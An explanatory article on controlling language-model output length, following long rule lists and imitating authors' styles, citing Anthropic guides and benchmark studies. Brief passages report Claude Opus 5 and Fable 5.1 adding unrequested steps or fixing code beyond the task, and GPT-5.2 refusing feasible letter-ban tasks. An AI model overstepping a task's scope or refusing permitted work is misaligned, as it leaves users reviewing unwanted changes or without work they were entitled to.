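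Their remedy, GLoBo, changes the probabilities of certain tokens while the model writes. It makes the stopping token impossible until the last section and blocks phrases that typically close a chat reply. Once a section has reached its planned length, the program waits for the end of a sentence, then makes the title of the next section much more likely. If no suitable break comes within about 100 tokens, it forces the transition.

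With GLoBo, Qwen2.5-7B wrote an average of 15,651 words in the story test, about 35 times as many as without it. The variation fell only from 17% to 14%. The paper's headline figures, a 148% increase in length and a 69% reduction in volatility, compare the method with LongWriter-8B rather than with Qwen2.5-7B. A language model judged the longer stories to be as good as the original short ones.

This result is strong evidence that the model didn't stop early simply because it couldn't write more. With the same parameters, it kept producing acceptable text once the program prevented it from ending the answer. But the program also kept track of the sections and their lengths, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have managed the whole structure alone. Similarly, the outlines in LIFEBench supplied a structure and led to much longer answers.

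Users of a chat product can't block the stopping token, because that requires access to the model's token probabilities. They can instead ask for an outline with a word count for each part, then request the parts one at a time. Each request is then for a few hundred words, and the models in LIFEBench scored far higher on average at that length than at several thousand.

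## Asking Claude to be brief

Getting a model to write less should be easier than getting it to write 8,000 words, because it can stay under an upper limit by stopping early. But when Anthropic limited the length of Claude Code's messages in April 2026, the coding agent seems to have become slightly worse at programming.

A coding agent works in a loop. The model makes a tool call, which is a request for the software to do something such as open a file or run a test. It reads the result, perhaps writes a sentence or two about what it found, and makes the next call. When it finishes, it writes a final response for the programmer. The messages along the way keep the programmer informed, but they also become part of the text the model reads before its next step.

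### The length limits of April 2026

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, tended to write a lot. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, writing more made it better at hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic tried to make it write less through training, the way Claude Code displays the model's thinking, and the system prompt. One addition to the prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". The exception was in the sentence about final responses, so it apparently didn't apply to the 25-word limit.

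Anthropic had tested the change for several weeks and seen no drop in the evaluations it ran. While investigating complaints about Claude Code, it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to see what each did, as xAI had done with Grok. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April.

Most of the complaints must have had other causes, because the company had been looking into them since early March. It eventually found three separate faults.

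| Change to Claude Code | Introduced | Fixed or withdrawn | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less thinking by default | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change made Claude Code faster, but users found it less intelligent. The bug made the model forgetful and repetitive in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic had dealt with both before it introduced the length limits, so neither explains the 3% drop.

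### How a limit on messages could affect code

The length limits included no instructions about programming. Anthropic did not explain how the limits lowered the quality of the code, but several explanations are plausible.

A model may use the messages between tool calls as working notes. The note "The login test fails only when the session has expired, so the fault is probably in the token check and not the form" uses 23 of the 25 words allowed, which leaves no room for a second finding. If the model leaves that finding out, it can't read it back later. The limits didn't apply to the model's separate thinking, however, so it could still have worked things out there.

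The model may also have taken a demand for short messages as a sign that the whole job should be quick, and checked its work less. Or the evaluation may have graded the final response as well as the code, so a model could lose marks for leaving out a detail. Anthropic would have to test the two limits separately and compare what the model did at each step to tell these explanations apart, and it reported no such test.

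The 3% figure is also hard to interpret. Anthropic did not say how many tasks the evaluation contained, how much its scores normally vary, or whether the drop was 3 percentage points or 3% of the earlier score. If an evaluation has 500 tasks and the model has a 70% chance of solving each one, two runs with the same prompt will typically differ by about 3 points through chance alone. Halving that difference would take 2,000 tasks.

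Running many evaluations also makes a false alarm more likely. If a line had no effect and each of 20 evaluations had a 5% chance of wrongly showing a drop, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. The best evidence against a false alarm is that the drop appeared in two models. If their results were independent, the chance that both would show a false drop on at least one of the 20 evaluations would be about 5%.

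A 3% drop on one evaluation, even if real, doesn't mean that Claude Code became 3% worse in general. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* calls it a "3 percent quality drop", which is a broader claim than Anthropic made. Some users' tasks may have suffered much more and others not at all. Anthropic also wrote that the limits hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes", so the same limits might be harmless in a different prompt.

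Withdrawing the limits was still sensible. Shorter messages were a small benefit, and Anthropic could remove the line with almost no downside, so it didn't need strong proof of harm. The company promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also told its developers to restrict instructions meant for one model to that model. The April limits were a response to Opus 4.7's wordiness, but they had also applied to two older models.

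### Opus 5: longer answers and extra steps

The problem returned with Opus 5 later that year. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, the model writes longer replies by default than earlier Opus models, and many of the reports and other documents it saves as files are longer too. It also readily announces what it is about to do and comments more when it corrects its earlier statements.

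Opus 5 can also do more work than the user asked for. It sometimes adds steps or applies its own judgement about what the task should be, and it more readily hands parts of a job to subagents, other instances of the model. It checks its work without being told to, so an old instruction to double-check makes it check too much. Anthropic advises developers to delete such instructions, which it says saves tokens without reducing quality.

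Asking Claude for a shorter reply doesn't stop it from doing work nobody requested. If it changes six files that nobody mentioned and reports this in 30 words, the programmer still has six files to review. The guide therefore has one sample instruction to keep responses "focused, brief, and concise" and another to deliver what the user asked for "at the scope intended".

Anthropic also wrote in the Opus 5 system card that the model's responses in multi-turn safeguard tests tended to be "lengthier and more detailed than is desirable". By contrast, a customer quoted in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* preferred the model to Opus 4.8 and called its responses "clearer and more concise". The customer was using it for open-ended analysis, possibly with a prompt that already asked for brevity. The guide and system card are better evidence of the model's default behavior, since a company has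 little reason to invent a flaw in its own product.

On 20 August 2026, The Daily Claude (2026), an unofficial newsletter that summarises Reddit discussions, reported three threads within 24 hours from developers who found Opus 5's writing hard to read. One had paused side projects after failing to fix the problem with custom instructions. Another said that the sentences barely made sense, and that Fable, Anthropic's more capable line of models, didn't have the problem. These are anecdotes, and nobody counted how common the problem was. The complaints also concern more than length, since a short reply can still make little sense.

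The same issue of the newsletter covered a new Claude Code output style called Concise. It puts the result first, leaves out the preamble and gives more detail on request. According to its description, Claude remains as thorough as before. That matters after April, because it means the style is meant to shorten the report without reducing the work. Several commenters doubted that output styles would fix Opus 5's writing.

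### Later models, and the opposite complaint

Fable 5.1 had nearly the opposite fault. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that the model writes fewer updates during long jobs than Fable 5 did and may send nothing for minutes at a time. Its last message may cover only the final step. Its prose can also be denser, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks.

Instructions written for older models can make a model that already gives few updates give even fewer. For example, developers had told some earlier, chattier models to "hold all findings for the final response". Anthropic recommends removing such lines before adding a request for more updates. It gives similar advice about rules against lists and bold type, because Fable 5.1 already uses less formatting than earlier models.

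Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the model communicates better, and that Anthropic acknowledged communication had been a concern with Opus 5. *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) says it gives a plain account of what it did. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) says it is much less likely than other recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given.

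Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* also notes that the model tends to finish the same task with fewer tokens than Opus 5. Its replies aren't necessarily shorter, because the total includes thinking and tool calls.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. Testers found that it communicated more clearly than earlier Fable models, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). However, Anthropic warns in its general guide that the model sometimes writes few updates during long jobs and may start work without saying what it's about to do. All these descriptions come from Anthropic or its testers, and none includes word counts for replies.

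Some users also found Opus 4.7 too terse, although Anthropic considered it verbose. Both could be right if the model gives short answers to simple questions and long ones to hard problems. A user who wanted a full explanation of something simple could then find it too terse, while a developer paying for every token on a hard problem could find it too verbose.

### Thinking less without writing less

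Developers who want shorter replies may try lowering the effort setting, which has five levels from "low" to "max" on recent Claude models. Effort mainly controls how much the model thinks before it answers or takes its next step. Anthropic says that lowering it on Opus 5 can reduce thinking without reliably shortening the reply. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says effort "barely changes" how long that model's replies are.

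A model's thinking and its reply are separate, and the model can shorten one without shortening the other. Suppose it writes 2,000 tokens of thinking and a 400-token reply. If a lower setting cuts the thinking to 500 tokens and leaves the reply alone, the total falls from 2,400 tokens to 900. The developer pays much less, but the user still has a 400-token reply to read.

There is also no strong reason to expect a model that thinks less to write less. Deciding what to leave out takes thought, so a model that thinks only briefly might include everything. A model that thinks for longer may cut more, or it may find more to report. The length of the reply probably depends more on the model's default style, which training can push towards longer replies because reward models tend to favour them.

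The effort setting doesn't affect every model in the same way. When Opus 4.5 came out, *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* described effort as governing the tokens in responses, tool calls and reasoning. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that Fable 5 elaborates beyond what a task needs, especially at higher effort, for example by surveying options it won't pursue and explaining causes at length. Lowering effort might therefore shorten that model's replies somewhat. Anthropic's guide to Opus 4.8 notes that higher effort also led to substantially more tool use in coding and search on that model.

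People who use the Claude apps can easily misunderstand the effort setting. When Anthropic added it to the apps, *Claude Opus 4.8* explained that lower effort gives faster responses and uses up a user's allowance more slowly. A user could reasonably assume that faster responses are also shorter.

Instructions about the reply are a poor way to control thinking. In Anthropic's tests, telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating did not stop it from thinking when effort was set to medium or above. The company recommends using the prompt to change the length of the model's replies.

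With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced a verbosity setting (low, medium or high) that lets developers control the length of the final answer separately from reasoning effort. An explicit instruction takes priority over the verbosity setting. If a user asks for five paragraphs, the model should write five at any level, though the paragraphs may be longer or shorter.

A verbosity of "low" doesn't specify a length, so it works more like a request to be brief than a word limit. For tighter control, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* recommends "clear and concrete length constraints", especially for business software and coding agents. A developer might, for example, allow two sentences for a yes-or-no question and two paragraphs for a product comparison. This advice doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's experience in April, since a limit on the final response may do less harm than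 a very tight one on everything the model writes as it works.

Developers who use Claude can also set a maximum number of tokens, which covers the thinking and the reply together. Anthropic recommends it as a hard limit on cost, but it is a poor way to get a short answer because the response stops when the total reaches the maximum, even if the answer is unfinished.

### "Be concise" and "at most 100 words"

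"Be concise" doesn't specify how short the answer should be or what to cut. The model probably starts from its own default. If it normally writes 600 words and cuts the answer to 400, it has become more concise, but the user may have wanted 50. If the model is already terse, the same instruction can make it leave out something the reader needs. A vague instruction is therefore likely to stop working well when a developer switches models. A limit of 100 words means the same for every model, and it has no effect if the answer would have been 80 words anyway.

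A vague instruction can also affect the substance of the work. Anthropic warns that if a developer asks Opus 5 to review code and "be conservative", the model may take this literally and report fewer problems, even if the developer only wanted to avoid false alarms. Anthropic suggests asking for every finding and filtering the list in a separate step, so that the model doesn't have to guess how much to leave out while looking for bugs.

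A limit such as "at most 100 words" can be checked, though models count their own words imperfectly. It sets a maximum length regardless of the task and leaves the choice of content to the model. Suppose an agent has fixed a login bug and needs 80 words to explain the fix and another 40 to explain a test that still fails. It has to shorten the explanation, leave out the failing test or break the limit. The agent could also meet the limit by writing only "Fixed the login bug", or by putting the full explanation in a file, which a limit on its final response wouldn't cover.

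The April rule combined a word limit with an exception for tasks that require more detail. The exception would have allowed the agent to mention the failing test, but only if the model decided that the task qualified. It also made the limit harder to check, because a program can count 120 words but can't easily tell whether the task needed them.

A model can also meet either kind of instruction by compressing its writing until it is hard to read. Anthropic says that in long sessions Fable 5 can lapse into dense shorthand full of arrows and refer to thinking the user never saw. It suggests telling the model to keep answers short by being selective, and to drop details that "don't change what the reader would do next". This gives the model a reason for each cut, which "be concise" and a word limit don't. In the login example, the failing test would stay because the programmer has to act on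 it, while the history of the bug could go. The model still has to judge what the reader would do next, so the instruction remains a soft constraint.

The same approach can limit extra work. Fable 5.1 sometimes fixed nearby code or saved more test files than a task warranted. Anthropic instructed it to report unrelated problems instead of fixing them, save only the tests the project needed, and complete everything the user had asked for. Unrequested additions fell substantially, with no measurable change in the model's task success rate. However, Anthropic published no figures for this test, and the April length limits had also passed weeks of testing before broader evaluations showed a drop.

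## Many rules in one prompt

A developer who adds an instruction for every fault, such as long replies or unwanted test files, can end up with dozens of rules in one prompt. Models follow short lists of rules fairly well but rarely follow every rule on a long one.

### One essay, up to 160 rules

In July 2026, *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were the same in every prompt: a word count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a set first word, a set closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. All the other rules required or banned particular words. A program checked each rule, and an essay counted as perfect only if it followed them all.

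Each model wrote 960 essays, 20 for every combination of six list lengths, four formats and two positions in the prompt. Each percentage in the table is the share of 160 essays that were perfect.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 or 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
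| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

Eliav's summary is almost right that the rate falls to zero by 80 rules for every model. The percentages work out to three perfect essays from Gemini and one from Qwen 27B, out of 800. The two Qwen models ran with reasoning turned off, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

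Eliav did not publish failures by type of rule, but reported that the drop to roughly zero by 80 rules also appears when only the five fixed rules are counted. With ten rules in the prompt, Sonnet 5 followed all five fixed rules in at least 93.8% of its essays, so the extra word rules must have made the fixed ones harder to follow. One likely reason is that fitting dozens of required words into a short essay leaves a model with less control over the essay's length and structure.

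The format of the list made little difference to most models. Switching from plain text to markdown raised or lowered the share of rules followed by about 5 percentage points at most. Gemini was the exception, following a share of the rules that was 18.1 points lower when 40 rules were in prose than when they were in plain text. Many of the affected answers contained no essay, only what looked like a fragment of the model's rule-checking.

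The position of the list mattered somewhat more. With 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share of rules followed by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered the share by 8.7 points for Gemini and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5. Developers can easily try both positions, but they can't assume that what works better for one model will work better for another.

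### The effect of multiplication

Small chances of breaking each rule add up over a long list, just as small chances of using a banned em dash add up over the many places where one would fit. If a model follows each of *n* rules with probability *p*, and following one doesn't affect its chances of following the others, it follows all of them with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Chance of following each rule | All 10 | All 40 | All 80 |
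|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 45% |
| 98% | 82% | 45% | 20% |
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 1.7% |

A model that follows each rule 98% of the time breaks an average of 1.6 rules out of 80, yet four in five of its answers contain at least one violation. The share of perfect answers is therefore a harsh measure, since an essay that follows 79 rules counts the same as one that follows none.

Sonnet 5 also became less reliable on each rule as the list grew, so multiplication alone doesn't explain Eliav's results. Its score with ten rules corresponds to a 99.4% chance of following each one. At that rate, 77% of its essays would have been perfect with 40 rules and 60% with 80. The actual figures were 23.8% and zero. The score with 40 rules corresponds to about 96.5% per rule, even though the added rules were probably easier than the five fixed ones.

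### Is there a sudden drop?

In August 2026, a larger study by Vasileva, *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 36 kinds of checkable constraint. These ranged from ordinary requirements, such as an exact number of paragraphs, to puzzle-like ones, such as starting each sentence with the last word of the one before. For each of about 4,500 prompts, a program picked between one and 12 constraints and put them in random order, discarding combinations it recognised as impossible.

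Vasileva describes the results as a "phase transition", a term from physics for an abrupt change such as water freezing. On average, the models satisfied the whole prompt 70.7% of the time with one constraint, 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with 12. But the formula that Vasileva fitted to these results is a smooth curve:

P(all *k* satisfied) = e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.003

Each extra constraint reduces the success rate by about 31% of its previous value, whether it is the second or the seventh, so the decline is steep but smooth. In the study, the success rate fell below 50% at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, six for Claude Opus 4.7, and three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. These figures are useful for comparing models, but they don't mark a sudden collapse in performance, because a smooth decline also has to cross 50% at some point.

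Vasileva tested whether failures were independent by measuring how often pairs of constraints failed together. The average was 0.067 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two constraints always fail together. The strongest links were between constraints that depend on the same feature. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks a rule about sentence count, and usually also a rule that the first letters of the sentences must spell a word. Vasileva concluded that failures are nearly independent, and that the chance of meeting every constraint is therefore roughly the product of the individual success rates.

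The published figures don't quite support this. With eight constraints, the models satisfied each one 40.7% of the time on average. If failures were independent, less than 0.1% of answers would satisfy all eight, but 5.7% did. Part of the gap arises because the average mixes strong and weak models, but it also appears within single models. With five constraints, Claude Opus 4.7 satisfied 80.2% of them. Independent failures would leave about 33% of its answers satisfying all five, but at least half did.

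Failures must therefore cluster, with some answers breaking several rules and others none. A refusal or an answer that stops early can break nearly every rule at once. Even weak correlations between failures add up, because eight rules form 28 pairs. Multiplying the success rates for each rule correctly predicts that long lists are hard to follow in full, but it can underestimate how often a model will succeed.

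This clustering also makes retries less useful. When Vasileva let three models answer each prompt five times and counted the best attempt, they could handle only one or two more constraints. The improvement was about two-fifths of what independent attempts would have given, because the models often failed the same prompts repeatedly. Asking for a plan first didn't help consistently. A higher token limit helped in some cases. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth with a maximum of 4,096 tokens per answer and second with 16,384. The other models had the lower limit, so the ranking partly reflects how many tokens each model needs.

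Models' compliance with constraints on structure fell about twice as fast as their compliance with constraints on words. They produced the right number of paragraphs in nearly every answer when that was the only constraint, but in only 40% of answers across the whole study. Compliance with a ban on a particular word fell only from 98% to 90%. This fits the trouble Eliav's models had with the fixed rules, most of which concern structure.

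### One forbidden letter, several kinds of failure

One of Vasileva's constraints forbade a particular letter anywhere in the answer. Models violated it for quite different reasons. The table gives the number of failures of each kind for three models.

| Model | Letter in the text itself | Letter in a restatement of the rule | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50 | 0 | 443 | 493 |
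| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 50 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72 | 46 | 28 | 146 |

A model can break a rule by restating it. If it begins by writing that it must avoid the letter "k", it has already used the letter, even if the essay that follows contains no "k". A model that refuses the task also breaks the rule, because it uses the letter while explaining why it considers the task impossible.

GPT-5.2 refused in 90% of its failures, so its score reflects when it refuses more than how well it can avoid a letter. GPT-5.5 also failed mainly by refusing, but much less often. About half of Opus 4.7's failures were in the text itself, and nearly a third were restatements of the rule. All 511 of Llama 3.1 405B's failures were in the text.

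Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. A developer could probably prevent many restatements by asking for the essay alone, or by having a program remove the model's comments. Neither would help if the model refuses or can't keep the forbidden letter out of its sentences.

The counts are approximate because a program sorted the failures by searching for typical phrases. An early version missed most restatements, and Vasileva had to widen the search. Some prompts were also deliberately contradictory, and the table doesn't separate these from the others, so some of the refusals may have been correct.

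### Rules about parts of an answer

Developers often need rules that apply to only one part of an answer. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a news brief in JSON, a format that lets software find each part by its label. The headline must include "report" and "policy" and have at most 60 characters, and a list must contain three items of at most 15 words each. A checker has to find the headline before it can count its characters. If the answer isn't valid JSON, every rule about its parts fails too.

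Mao and Chen tested seven models on 600 prompts with up to three levels of nesting. At level 0, every rule applied to the whole answer. The table shows how often the three best models satisfied all the rules in a prompt.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |

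The other four models scored 4% or less at level 3. As an explanation, Mao and Chen suggest that instruction tuning mostly uses prompts without nested rules. That is plausible, but prompts with more levels also tend to have more rules, and the results don't separate the two effects. It would be fairer to compare a flat prompt with a prompt that has one level of nesting and the same number of rules.

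The hardest type of rule required an exact number of characters. GPT-5.5 succeeded 90.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 77.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 68.2%, while the other four models succeeded between 24% and 32% of the time. All seven did better on exact word counts, which are also difficult. Mao and Chen note that IFEval includes checks for word counts but not for exact character counts, so models may have had less practice with characters. Characters also match tokens even less closely than words do.

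### When rules conflict

Sometimes no answer can follow every rule. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a conflict as two instructions that a model can't satisfy together, such as "Respond in English" and "Respond in French". Longer lists create more chances for conflict, because ten rules form 45 pairs and 80 rules form 3,160. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that growing tension between instructions helps explain why models do worse as developers add instructions.

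Rules can also interfere with one another without directly contradicting. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to write marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts with up to 20 constraints. Requiring certain keywords made it harder for most of the models to meet a target for easy reading, probably because some keywords were long or technical.

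Models often answer prompts with conflicting instructions without mentioning the conflict. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that many models could identify conflicting constraints when asked to look for them. But without that request, only 32% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to prompts with one or two conflicts showed any awareness of them. With five or six conflicts, 64% did. The model dates from 2024, and newer models may mention conflicts more often.

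Vasileva gave models prompts with contradictory rules. When one rule banned a letter and another required words containing it, the models usually included the words and almost never avoided the letter. But when one rule required numbers in digits and another banned digits, they mostly obeyed the ban. Models therefore don't consistently favour requirements over bans. Vasileva used only a few prompts for each kind of contradiction, so other wordings might give different results.

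### Rules from earlier in the conversation

A user may also state a rule once and expect the model to follow it for the rest of the conversation. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested this with seven models. Each conversation opened with a rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points. Later messages didn't repeat the rule but often made it harder to follow, for example by asking for the pros and cons of several approaches. The researchers checked the answers at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12.

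The average success rate fell only slightly, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 62.4%, compared with about 96% for the other six models. Its rate fell 10 points between turns 3 and 12, but with about 25 answers at each turn, that is only two or three answers. The researchers call the problem "State Integrity Collapse", which overstates an average decline of 0.9 points.

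The researchers also tested whether models failed because they had forgotten the rule. At each test, they made two copies of the conversation, then asked the next question in one and asked the model to restate the rule in the other. In 88.6% of failures, the model could still state the rule it had just broken. Leaving out Gemini lowered this only to 84.4%. Most of these failures were therefore not caused by forgetting, so a bigger memory would not necessarily prevent them.

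*Style Amnesia* (2025) found the same pattern in speech models. They began to lose a requested speaking style after one turn, though most could still recall it. A soft constraint such as speaking style may fade faster than a rule about bullet points, but the two studies used different kinds of model.

Models seem to follow instructions less reliably in longer conversations. Kutomanov's review of earlier research in *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes SEQUOR, a test with 50-turn conversations. Accuracy fell by more than 11% from the first turn to the last with one constraint, and by more than 38% with several. The review also describes a 2024 test in which models answered questions about images while the list of rules grew. Repeating all the rules at the end of the prompt raised the share of rules followed by an average of 22.3 percentage points. A user can do much the same by restating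 an important rule in the latest message.

### How realistic the lists are

Few products need an essay with more than a hundred required or forbidden words. The closest real equivalent is probably a company's list of banned phrases, which a separate program can enforce more reliably than a prompt can. Vasileva estimates that real systems usually combine two to six broad requirements, such as format, length and tone, with unstated expectations.

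Mao and Chen examined 1,232 prompt templates from applications on GitHub. About a third asked for an answer with rules inside other rules, but only 25 had three or more levels. The last column of their results therefore describes an unusual case, while the large drop at level 1 matters to many developers.

Many real rules are also conditional. A customer service prompt might contain 80 rules of which only ten apply to a question about refunds. The model then has fewer rules to follow in one answer, but it has to work out which ones apply. Lists in which every rule always applies don't test this.

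Purpura and colleagues used constraints closer to those in ordinary business writing, and their results are more mixed. Models followed a requested tone more than 99% of the time, but a language model judged the tone on a scale from 1 to 10, and a middling score was enough to pass. A program checked whether models followed an instruction to organise the text into lists with dashes. The rate at which they did ranged from 99% for Llama 3.3 70B to 7% for a small DeepSeek model.

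Lenient judges can make long lists of instructions look much easier to follow than they are. According to Kutomanov, a model judged that 65.7% of answers in the tests behind *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) followed all ten of their instructions, but programs found that only 21.3% did. *ULTRABENCH* (2025), by Yun, Peng and Shang, combined about 70 hard and soft constraints per prompt. GPT-4.1 satisfied more than 70% of the individual constraints but consistently failed to satisfy all of them at once.

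The most realistic test in Kutomanov's review is AgentIF, which uses system prompts and requests from real agent applications. The best model followed every constraint in fewer than 30% of cases, so models miss rules in realistic prompts as well as in artificial lists. The limit of about 80 rules, however, applies only to the models and essays Eliav tested. Eliav advises developers to redesign a prompt once it reaches about 40 simultaneous rules, for example by splitting the work into several steps or adding a separate check, but did not test whether either change helps.

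## Asking for a particular writer's style

Some styles would take far more than 40 rules to describe. A user who wants a page in the style of Margaret Atwood can't easily list what makes her prose distinctive, so they will probably name her or paste in samples. A developer can also fine-tune a model on her books. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning for imitating well-known authors and found that fine-tuning did far better.

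### Fifty authors, two methods

The researchers chose 50 authors, including Atwood, Haruki Murakami and Junot Díaz, and recruited 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes to imitate them. Each writer received 20 samples of an author's work, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of a real passage, then wrote up to 450 words covering the same content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same prompt.

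For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained that author's copy to write the excerpt from the summary. They left the test passage out of this training.

Judges compared an excerpt written by a human with one written by a model, without knowing which was which. To judge quality, they picked the better-written excerpt. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and picked the excerpt closer to it. The judges were the 28 writers, who never rated their own work, and 516 general readers with college degrees.

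The paper reports odds ratios, which can look more dramatic than percentages. If judges pick the model's excerpt with probability *p*, its odds of winning are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the human excerpt's odds are the inverse. The paper divides the first by the second, so

odds ratio = (*p* / (1 − *p*))²

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that the model won 74% of the time. The table shows how often judges chose the model's excerpt, with the odds ratio in brackets. The paper gives the percentages for fine-tuning, and the formula gives the others.

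| Judges and question | Prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| General readers, style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |
| General readers, quality | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports different percentages for the same experiment. By its count, the trained writers preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases when the model was prompted, and the model's text in 62% after fine-tuning. These figures match 124 of 150 pairs and 56 of 90, so they are probably based on the majority verdict for each pair rather than on every judge's choice.

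The trained writers are the better guide to style. They agreed with one another moderately well, while the general readers hardly agreed. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also found that the general readers mostly cited flow and clarity to explain their choices, whereas the writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax.

The prompt evidently gave a skilled person enough information to write a better imitation than the models did. The models had probably also seen much of these authors' work in their original training, so their weak results with prompting seem to come more from failing to use information than from lacking it. The amount of extra training text didn't seem to matter much either. Fine-tuned models won more than half of the style comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors, and their success was unrelated to how much each author had written, though Tony Tulathimutte's model was trained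 on two books and Murakami's on 22.

The two conditions differed in more than fine-tuning. The prompted excerpts came from three models, while the fine-tuned ones came only from GPT-4o, which wrote one excerpt for each author. The researchers also had GPT-4o correct the grammar and any "awkward construction" in the fine-tuned excerpts, which may have raised their scores for quality. This editing is less likely to explain the larger gain in style, since it would tend to make a text less distinctive.

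### Did fine-tuning add a style or remove one?

Fine-tuning may have helped more by removing GPT-4o's default style than by teaching it each author's style. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97% of the excerpts produced by prompting alone and 3% of those produced after fine-tuning. Among the prompted excerpts, the trained writers were less likely to choose those that Pangram rated as more machine-like.

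In a statistical analysis, the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the writers' choices with prompting, and for almost none of it after fine-tuning. Together, the three features that Chakrabarty and colleagues measured accounted for about a quarter. The writers were evidently reacting to other things too, some of which may also belong to the default style.

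A strong default style would make novelists particularly hard to imitate. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compared models' continuations of three kinds of story with human writing. Style varied a good deal between the three kinds in the human stories, but these differences were more than 90% smaller in the continuations by fully trained models. The continuations differed most from human writing in professional literary fiction, which is what most of the 50 authors write.

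Removing a model's default style doesn't give it a particular author's voice. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a way to suppress that style by changing the model's internal activity. In one example, a description of rain included the phrases "whispered its secrets" and "majestic cumulonimbus" before the change. Afterward, the model wrote short, plain sentences, such as "It was just so hard to see", which don't resemble Atwood's prose.

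Some excerpts from the fine-tuned models also had features specific to the author being imitated. The Tulathimutte model used the crude vocabulary of his fiction, and the Díaz model mixed English with Spanish slang. Both explanations are therefore probably partly right. A better test, which the experiment didn't include, would be to ask the model trained on Murakami to imitate Díaz. If that model did nearly as well as the Díaz model, most of the benefit would come from losing the default style.

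### Descriptions, examples and training in 2026

Newer models also struggle to imitate people from examples. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models three reviews by each of 100 Amazon customers and asked for a new review in the same style. One prompt contained only basic instructions, and another added detailed guidance on style. A program called LUAR measured how close each new review was to the customer's own writing. An imitation succeeded if it was closer than a set cutoff. They chose the cutoff that best separated pairs of human reviews by the same person from pairs by different people.

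GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2% of the time with the basic prompt and 3% with the guidance, while Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 3% to zero. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 29% and 36% of the time, but it copied many of the customers' sentences. Even with the detailed prompt, which strongly warned against copying, 690 sentences matched the examples exactly. The researchers found 58 such matches in total when they compared one half of each customer's reviews with the other.

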